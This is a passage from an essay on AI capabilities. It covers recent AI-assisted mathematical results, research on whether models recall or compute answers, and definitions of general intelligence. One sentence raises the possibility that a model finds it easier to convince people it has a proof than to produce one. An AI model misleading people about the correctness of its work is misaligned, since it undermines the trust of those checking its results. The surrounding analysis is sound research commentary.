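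The nine disagreed somewhat about how much credit this deserves. Arul Shankar thought it showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's, and was a little less impressed once he learned that it was a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same group of experts would have found it with similar effort if anyone had asked them to look for a counterexample, but nobody had a reason to ask.

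Tim Gowers tried to make the question measurable. Suppose an expert needs $k$ bits of hints to find a proof, and then time $t$ to work it out. Without the hints, the expert could try all $2^k$ possibilities, so the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t.$$

For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalize the grid, and to let the degree grow while keeping the primes small. Gowers stressed that he was speculating, but he guessed that the full list was fairly short, and shorter than the list for the 2010s breakthrough on the related distinct distances problem. He would still have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field, without hesitation.

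I find Wood's point the strongest reason for restraint, but it also gives some reason against it. Deciding that a widely believed conjecture is worth attacking is part of research, and Alon wrote that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed. Tsimerman warned that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

Within days, Bloom and three others used related techniques to disprove another old conjecture, in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), so mathematicians could use the model's work elsewhere. I'd call that work a new combination with one original step, close to a new method. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the "Sparks" tests and now leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, claimed less in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new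 that nobody saw coming". But in 2023 he had asked only for a theorem that no human had proved, and the model had met that standard.

### Three points that land on one

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn several numbers into equally many new ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, one can undo the map locally, meaning that nearby points never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can then undo the whole map. The one-variable case is easy because the condition forces the slope to be constant, so the graph is a straight line.

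In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables:

$$\begin{aligned}
F_1 &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
F_2 &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
F_3 &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A student can check this by hand. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every logical step. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

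Could the model have stumbled on it? The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought brute force highly unlikely. For a map of this degree, up to 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, whereas a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (The map has three polynomials, but 360 is still far too few.)

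This argument applies to a blind search. If you double $x$, halve $y$ and quarter $z$, each output of the map is multiplied by a constant. A search limited to maps with this symmetry would have far fewer unknowns, but a person or a model would first have to think of limiting it that way.

Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation, which Tao retold with simpler tools. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, so it arises in three ways, depending on which factor you choose as the linear polynomial. This is why the map sends three points to one. If the chosen factor is clearly distinct from the others, a small change can't mix them up, so the map is locally reversible. The last step is to find a three-dimensional slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One type of slice works, but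 Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason why.

The explanation uses classical objects, but it came after the map, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. The answer is certainly new, but the unit distance proof is better evidence of an original idea, because mathematicians could read the model's chain of thought.

### Successes, failures and costs

Famous solutions don't reveal how often models fail. These attempts give both numbers:

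| Attempt | Problems tried | New results | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | — |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | Up to $300 per problem |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372 | Very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result |

The rates aren't comparable, because the lists differ greatly in difficulty. Bloom chose the 68 problems for FrontierMath Erdős as the most interesting and apparently difficult of those still open, and a model had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the results in OpenAI's October release were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems tried.

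Four other models scored zero on FrontierMath Erdős, including Claude Fable 5, which produced the Jacobian counterexample. One impressive result is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will do on other hard problems.

Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra brought its total to 5 of 68, at a cost of over $220,000. One of the five was a question from 1931 about sets of $n$ whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The first $n$ powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, with a largest number of $2^{n-1}$. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$, but Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction.

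Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. On a first inspection, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments for each problem. Astra failed every attempt at most of the other problems. Lucky finds from a huge search should be hard to repeat, so these successes seem to reflect a limited but repeatable ability more than luck.

### Are counterexamples the easy part?

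Gowers was relieved in May that the model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He also predicted that models would soon produce solutions that are harder to explain away.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before the post, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar share, 21%, for OpenAI's October release. So models don't seem to depend on counterexamples more than people do.

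Mentions measure fame more than depth. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes that the value of AI's contributions to mathematics is hard to quantify. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had no doubt that mathematicians would find many uses for the "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers once they understood them.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the article, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers.

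The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance result is. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He also released the proof without an ordinary paper, which makes it much harder for others to judge how original the ideas are.

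### Why mathematics suits these models

A computer can check a formal proof, so developers can reward a model for correct proofs during training without paying anyone to mark them, and can then let the model try until a proof passes. Few other kinds of work allow this, so success in mathematics is limited evidence about fields where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a plausible one. Wood noted that even in mathematics, it may be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

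The models also worked on problems that people had already posed. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observed that the best autonomous results came from working through entire lists of problems, while people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply. He thought that famous problems in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, usually need new theory, not just a clever argument. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test whether a model can develop such a theory or ask a good question.

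### Language models in general, and GPT-4 in particular

The strict version of the sceptical view, that a language model can only return what was in its training data, is false. Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is harder to refute, but it should fail on problems that require search. OpenAI's model wrote the unit distance proof in one go, and people checked it only afterwards. Shankar, who read the chain of thought, described what amounts to a search, in which the model tried a vast array of ideas and then worked quite methodically once it hit on the crucial one.

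Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often recombine existing ideas. A sceptic can still say that the model did only that. But if recombination can answer questions that generations of experts couldn't, we can no longer infer much about what a model can't do from the fact that it "only" recombines ideas.

These results don't show that GPT-4 could solve such problems. It was not a reasoning model, and it did not search in this way. Even GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, solved none of Bloom's 68 problems. The 2026 results do refute one argument against general intelligence in GPT-4, that a system trained to predict text could never produce anything new. They don't change the evidence from GPT-4's own tests, such as its failure on new Codeforces problems.

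## Do models store answers or learn procedures?

Models do both. In those that researchers have been able to examine, some answers come from stored facts, some from partial rules that together usually produce the right answer, and some from methods that also work on new inputs. The mix depends on the task.

A stored answer and a calculated one look the same, so test scores can't show which one a model gave. Researchers can instead trace an answer back to the training texts that made it more likely, or examine the network's computation as it produces the answer. The first method requires the training data, and the second requires the model's parameters. OpenAI never released either for GPT-4, so the evidence comes from other models and applies to GPT-4 only by analogy.

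### Common numbers and rare ones

The simplest way to link a model's answers to its training data is to count how often the terms in a question appear in that data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) did this for numbers in the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection of English text. They then tested three models trained on the Pile, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. The models had to add or multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50.

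For each task, the researchers ranked the first numbers by how common they were and calculated a performance gap:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy on the most common tenth} - \text{accuracy on the rarest tenth}.$$

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on common numbers than on rare ones. It was over 20 points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23. On addition, it got 88.2% right, and the gap was 16.8 points. Even the rare numbers appeared millions of times in the Pile, GPT-J's training data.

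A model that had fully learned to multiply should do about as well with 23 as with 24. But small and round numbers are both more common in text and easier to multiply, so difficulty probably explains some of the 77.6-point gap. The gap grew to 89.9 points when the researchers counted how often the first number appeared within a few words of the correct answer. We would expect this if GPT-J had stored some products, though easy products may also appear in text more often.

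GPT-J showed almost no gap on one task, converting decades to years. After eight examples, it was nearly perfect however common the number was. The task only requires writing a zero at the end of the number, and GPT-J had apparently learned this as a rule.

### Which documents made an answer more likely?

Counting numbers misses texts that teach a method without using the numbers in the question. To find out whether a particular document helped, one could delete it, train the model again and check whether the answer had become less likely. Nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect from the finished model:

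$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(x,\theta)$ is the loss on document $x$, and $f$ is the log probability of the answer. Training on $x$ pushes the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L$, which lowers the loss on $x$. The matrix $H$ describes how steeply the loss on the whole training set rises as the parameters move away from their current values. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would make the model much worse on other documents. Multiplying by $\nabla f$ converts the shift in parameters into a change in the answer's log probability. A positive score means that giving $x$ slightly more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

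In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied an approximation of this formula to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. They scored 5 million training documents for their influence on each answer.

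With the smaller model, the answer appeared somewhere in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. Answers missing from the documents don't fully explain the difference, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the result of an intermediate step but did not rank among the top 500.

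The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. For the slope of a line through $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, documents that gave the formula $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$ in mathematics or code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a short JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Most factual questions didn't show this overlap, nor did most control questions, which looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning.

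The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning could have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues thought this unlikely for something as common as subtracting small numbers. They also chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80%, so the results provide little evidence about problems that models often get wrong. They concluded only that models can, in principle, reason by combining procedures from related documents, and may still retrieve answers in other cases.

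### Does the tracing method work?

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on cases where they knew which texts had taught the model something. They trained one small model on a full set of texts and another on the same texts without the sentences that contained a certain fact or grammatical pattern. If only the first model learned it, those sentences must have made the difference, and influence functions should rank them highly if they work well.

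The method worked well for some grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the right pattern. It did worse on facts, where the best figures were 35% on one collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. Many of the other top-ranked sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

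This weakens one part of the argument from the Cohere models. If influence functions often miss the sentences that taught a fact, an answer's absence from the top 500 is poor evidence that the model didn't use it. The contrast between the two kinds of question is more robust, because Ruis and colleagues applied the same method to both, and random errors would tend to make a real difference look smaller. The finding that documents with the slope formula ranked so highly doesn't depend on what the method missed.

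The retraining also suggests that an answer that looks like pure recall can be partly an educated guess. By the researchers' test, the full Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its training data supported. The second model trained without any sentence in which the filter found both halves of such a fact, yet it missed only 261 of the 660. The filter may have overlooked some sentences. The test was also multiple choice, so the model could use related information, such as that someone with a Polish name was probably born in Poland.

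### A subtraction done by many partial rules

A network consists of layers, and each layer transforms the numbers from the previous one. A neuron is a unit in a layer that produces a large output when its input fits a certain pattern. Researchers can test whether a neuron helps cause the network's answer by replacing the neuron's output and checking whether the answer changes.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open models, including Llama 3 8B, do arithmetic. For each operation, about 200 neurons (1.5%) per layer in the second half of Llama were enough to account for most correct answers. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule. For example, one neuron became active when the result lay between 150 and 180, as in 226 − 68, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range.

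Rough rules can combine to produce an exact answer. Suppose that a second rule favours numbers ending in 8, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. Each rule adds a little to the score of every number that fits it, instead of crossing out the numbers that don't, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

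Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules still favoured the right answer, which limited the drop. The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums.

They also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training. The earliest version they examined already relied on such rules, and the model developed its final set gradually. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, such as recalling memorized sums.

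Such a collection of rules could help to explain why models fail on longer multiplications without a written chain of thought, since rules that fit numbers up to 1,000 may not work on larger ones. However, Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, while the written method taught in schools requires separate digits. A model that reads digits one at a time might learn something closer to the school method.

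### 36 + 59 inside Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025) found a more organized version of this in their company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number that ends in 9.

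When Claude adds 36 and 59, the calculation divides into two paths:

| Stage | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One number near 36, the other near 60 | One number ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

One path estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other finds that it ends in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The network doesn't use the school method of carrying a 1 to the next column, but when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described that method. A model's explanation of its own arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated.

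Claude has memorized that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5, just as most people memorize the sums of single digits. There are only 100 pairs of last digits but 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so Claude uses a small memorized table as part of a procedure that works for far more sums than the table contains.

The same feature also became active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one list of references, Claude had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number is the number of years since 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, another sum of numbers ending in 9 and 6. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This experiment shows that Claude was adding rather than recalling a stored date.

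Stored and calculated answers can also contribute to the same response. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step affected the answer. They also found a shortcut that ran alongside this two-step route.

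These cases show that Claude can work in this way, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and reported only successful cases. The substitute network is also an imperfect copy. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar substitute for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The method also can't explain why a model moves information from one word to another. The best evidence comes from experiments on Claude itself, such as the one with the changed publication year.

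### The same sum as a story or a program

A rule is more useful if it works however someone phrases the question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as bare sums, word problems and lines of Python. A small set of neurons contributed to the answer in all three formats, and usually followed the same type of rule in each.

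The models sometimes solved a calculation in one format but failed in another. When the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one, they corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They concluded that the models already had the necessary neurons but had failed to activate them properly.

The shared neurons are good evidence that the models don't learn arithmetic separately for each format. The repairs are less informative because the researchers copied activity from the later layers at the final token, where a simple program can already read the answer. They may therefore have copied the finished answer, which would correct the output without showing what had gone wrong earlier.

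How models calculate is still an open question. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that some studies find collections of rules of thumb and others find more structured methods that work digit by digit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that rough and exact computation may coexist in the same model. Claude, for example, adds numbers using both an approximate path and an exact one.

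### A board that nobody described

Doing well on a task may require more than rules for individual answers. For example, a chess player who hears only the moves has to keep track of where the pieces are. Researchers use the term "world model" for an internal representation that tracks the situation a text describes.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) studies Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps. The network received only the moves, without the rules or any description of a board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Othello has far too many possible games for the network to have stored them all.

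The researchers reconstructed the board from the network's internal activity using a probe, a small program trained to read information from another network's activity. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that a very simple probe was enough if it labelled discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

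A probe can show that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for such use by training networks on Othello games, then briefly training them on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that uses the board position should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their trained transformer (the type of network behind GPT-4) scored 0.70 on this and an untrained one scored 0.71, so learning to predict moves had not helped.

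When they trained a network to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a position with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. So it had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. The networks may therefore represent a great deal about the board, but in a form that suits predicting legal moves and transfers poorly to other questions, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

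### Accurate orbits, wrong gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly in systems that it hadn't seen, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect. They wanted to know whether it had discovered Newton's law of gravitation behind these orbits,

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

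in which the force depends on the two masses and the distance $r$ between them. They trained the network further to predict forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. On one set of solar systems, the best fit was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which ignores both the distance and the second mass. Four other sets gave four other formulas, all wrong. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law.

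That comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a list of positions barely reveals it. No network could have predicted the forces well from the orbits alone, and the strange formulas may partly reflect this missing information. The Othello experiment doesn't have this problem, because the moves completely determine the board.

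The result still shows that near-perfect prediction doesn't require the underlying law. Astronomers could predict orbits from Kepler's ellipses decades before Newton explained them. But the result doesn't show what a large language model would learn, because this network was trained only on orbits and nothing in its training required it to learn about forces.

### A puzzle with a million known solutions

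It is never certain which problems are new to GPT-4, but the training data is fully known in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026). Bhatia trained a small GPT on solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The solutions were lists of moves that another program had produced for a million randomly scrambled boards, and the model learned to continue these lists.

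The model then solved 99.9% of new scrambled boards. It can't have stored the solutions, because the million training boards are only about 0.00001% of the puzzle's more than 10 trillion solvable arrangements. On 2,996 of 3,000 test boards, it made exactly the same moves as the program it had learned from.

But the model failed when the starting board was one move from being solved, and when the board was already solved and it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%. Only about one in three million randomly scrambled boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained none as starting boards.

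The model had, however, been trained on the last move of a million solutions. Each solution passed through a board one move from finished, but only after a long list of earlier moves. If the model had learned to choose each move from the current board alone, those earlier moves wouldn't have mattered. It had learned a procedure that works on trillions of unseen boards but still depends on starting from a typical one. A test on random boards would not have revealed this dependence.

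### What this suggests about GPT-4

GPT-4 most likely relies on a similar mixture. It would answer a question about a date mostly from recall, a short sum with partial rules and small stored tables, and a familiar kind of algebra problem with a procedure learned from many worked examples. This would fit its results on shift ciphers, where it seems to have learned a procedure tied to the common shifts. It would also fit its results on base-9 sums, most of which it got right once it had seen solved examples.

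Kambhampati's phrase "approximate retrieval" doesn't specify what a model retrieves. In the *Polymer* case, the researchers could tell that Claude had stored the last digit of 9 + 6 but worked out the year.

None of these studies examined the leading models of 2026, and most looked at answers produced without a long chain of thought. A reasoning model can write out the carrying steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku described but did not use, and use them as input as it continues. Its network may still use partial rules for each short step, but writing the steps out can combine those rules into a method that works on much longer problems.

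## Is GPT-4, or any later model, generally intelligent or superintelligent?

GPT-4 was not generally intelligent under most definitions researchers use, although it could do an unusually wide range of tasks for its time. The leading models of late 2026 meet some of these definitions but not others, and none is superintelligent.

It is unclear how to classify any of these models under Chollet's definition, because the definition depends on how much knowledge and practice a system started with, which nobody has measured. Most other definitions compare what a system can do with what people can do, but they differ in which people are used for the comparison and how many tasks the system has to do well.

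### Levels of performance

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "levels of AGI", which rate a system by how well it performs and whether it does so on a narrow task or a wide range of non-physical tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the ratings depend only on the system's results, not on how it gets them.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
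| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

A program can rate very high on this scale and still be narrow. Morris and colleagues rated AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, a virtuoso. According to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces their table, they placed ChatGPT on the first level of general systems and left the higher levels empty.

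GPT-4 belongs on the first level too. Even on the bar exam, its most famous success, Martínez estimates that it scored slightly below the median of those who passed. On Codeforces it was below the 5th percentile. The second level requires a system to reach the median only on most tasks, which allows for a few bad results, but GPT-4 did poorly against skilled people in too many fields.

Whether GPT-4 counts as generally intelligent depends heavily on whom it is compared with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "AGI" for a system of roughly median human intelligence and equates this with the "competent" level. But the median adult can't write a computer program or pass a bar exam, so in any specialised subject the median adult is much easier to outperform than the median skilled adult. GPT-4 outperformed the median adult in many academic subjects, but it was worse than ordinary people at working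 out the rule of a coloured-grid puzzle.

It is now plausible that the best models of late 2026 reach the second level, matching the median skilled adult on most tasks that one can do at a computer, but nobody has shown this. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June, described the models of that time as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Since then, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 has risen from under 1% to 100%, which removes one of the clearest examples of something that ordinary people could do and models couldn't. However, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) points out that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

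It is also odd for a scale to have five grades of performance but only two of generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose grading generality as well. An agent reaches one of their upper grades when it can operate successfully across most human cognitive domains. This approach fits language models better, since GPT-4 was plainly not narrow in the way AlphaGo is, whether or not it was general.

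### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and the critic Gary Marcus. They took their list of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

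| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4's total is low partly because the version that Hendrycks and colleagues scored handled only text. Without vision, hearing and the 8 points of working memory that involve images or sound, 72 points remain. GPT-4 scores 27 of them (37.5%) and GPT-5 scores 45 (62.5%). So being limited to text explains only a small part of GPT-4's shortfall.

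The zero for on-the-spot reasoning is more serious. Hendrycks and colleagues define this reasoning as the ability to solve problems for which learned habits are not enough, and they test it with deduction, finding hidden rules, planning and working out what other people know. A zero seems too harsh for a model that solved most base-9 sums after a few examples, but it is consistent with GPT-4's near-zero score on ARC-AGI-1.

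The scores depend heavily on which tasks are used to test each ability. GPT-4 got full marks for arithmetic, where the sample question is a word problem about someone who buys bags of pens. GPT-4's training included problems of this kind. It would have lost points if the test had used three-digit multiplication, which it got right only 59% of the time in tests by Dziri and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other graders could give different scores.

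Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. A typical question in this category is what the model discussed with the user yesterday. Developers compensate by giving a model very long inputs or letting it search saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. The researchers think these will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

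Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding up the scores at all. Under equal weights, a system that scores 90% on speed earns 9 points for it even if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could reach a total of 90 and still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. The result also depends heavily on the formula, since multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero.

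David Duffy, commenting on the post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, compared language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He argued that such deficits don't stop someone from being generally intelligent. This seems right about people, who had usually learned a great deal before they fell ill. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a zero for long-term memory as decisive, but the score still matters because a colleague who forgot every working day would be unable to do most jobs.

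The models of late 2026 would surely score higher than GPT-5. In reasoning, GPT-5 lost points on finding hidden rules and adapting to feedback, and the ARC-AGI-3 games require both. It is less clear that the newer models would score much higher on memory. Compaction lets a model carry a summary of its work through a long task but doesn't change the model's parameters, so Hendrycks and colleagues would probably count it as another workaround.

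### Paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". GPT-4 wasn't close to meeting this definition. It could draft a letter or a short program, but it needed a person to set each task and check the result, and it couldn't do any physical work.

The later models don't meet this definition either, although programming agents have come closer to it in their own field. An agent that finishes a day's programming task half the time is valuable, but software is a small part of the economy, and "most" economically valuable work includes nursing, building and cooking. If the definition is restricted to work done at a computer, as it often is in conversation, the question is open, and the answer depends on how often an agent can finish a whole job without supervision.

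Money has been at stake in the definition of AGI. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. Since October 2025, an independent panel of experts has had to verify any such declaration. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that the two companies had considered an even simpler test, whether an AI could generate $100 billion in profit, but object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

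Economic evidence can also understate a model's intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms get meaningful returns from it. They find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But firms can be slow to reorganise around a new technology, so even a very capable model may add little to productivity at first. A forecast from 2025 is also poor evidence about models that came out a year later.

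### The statistical sense of general intelligence

Psychologists also use "general intelligence" for a pattern in test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He explained this with a single factor, $g$. In the simplest version, a person's score on test $j$, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

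$$x_j = \lambda_j\, g + e_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test reflects $g$ and $e_j$ is everything particular to that test. If the $e_j$ are unrelated to one another, tests $j$ and $k$ have a correlation of $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. Over $K$ tests, $g$ then accounts for a share of the variation in scores equal to

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\lambda_j^2.$$

If every $\lambda_j$ is 0.7, each pair of tests correlates at 0.49 and $g$ accounts for 49% of the variation. Human data is similar, with average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

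Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, including GSM8K and parts of MMLU, as if the models were people taking an intelligence test. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, more than it does in people. Some of the difference arises because long benchmarks measure a model very precisely, and because the set had no spatial tasks, so its tests were more alike than the parts of a human intelligence test.

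Other studies found a weaker or more complicated pattern. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three factors instead of one, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, which would be surprising if a single ability determined performance on every task.

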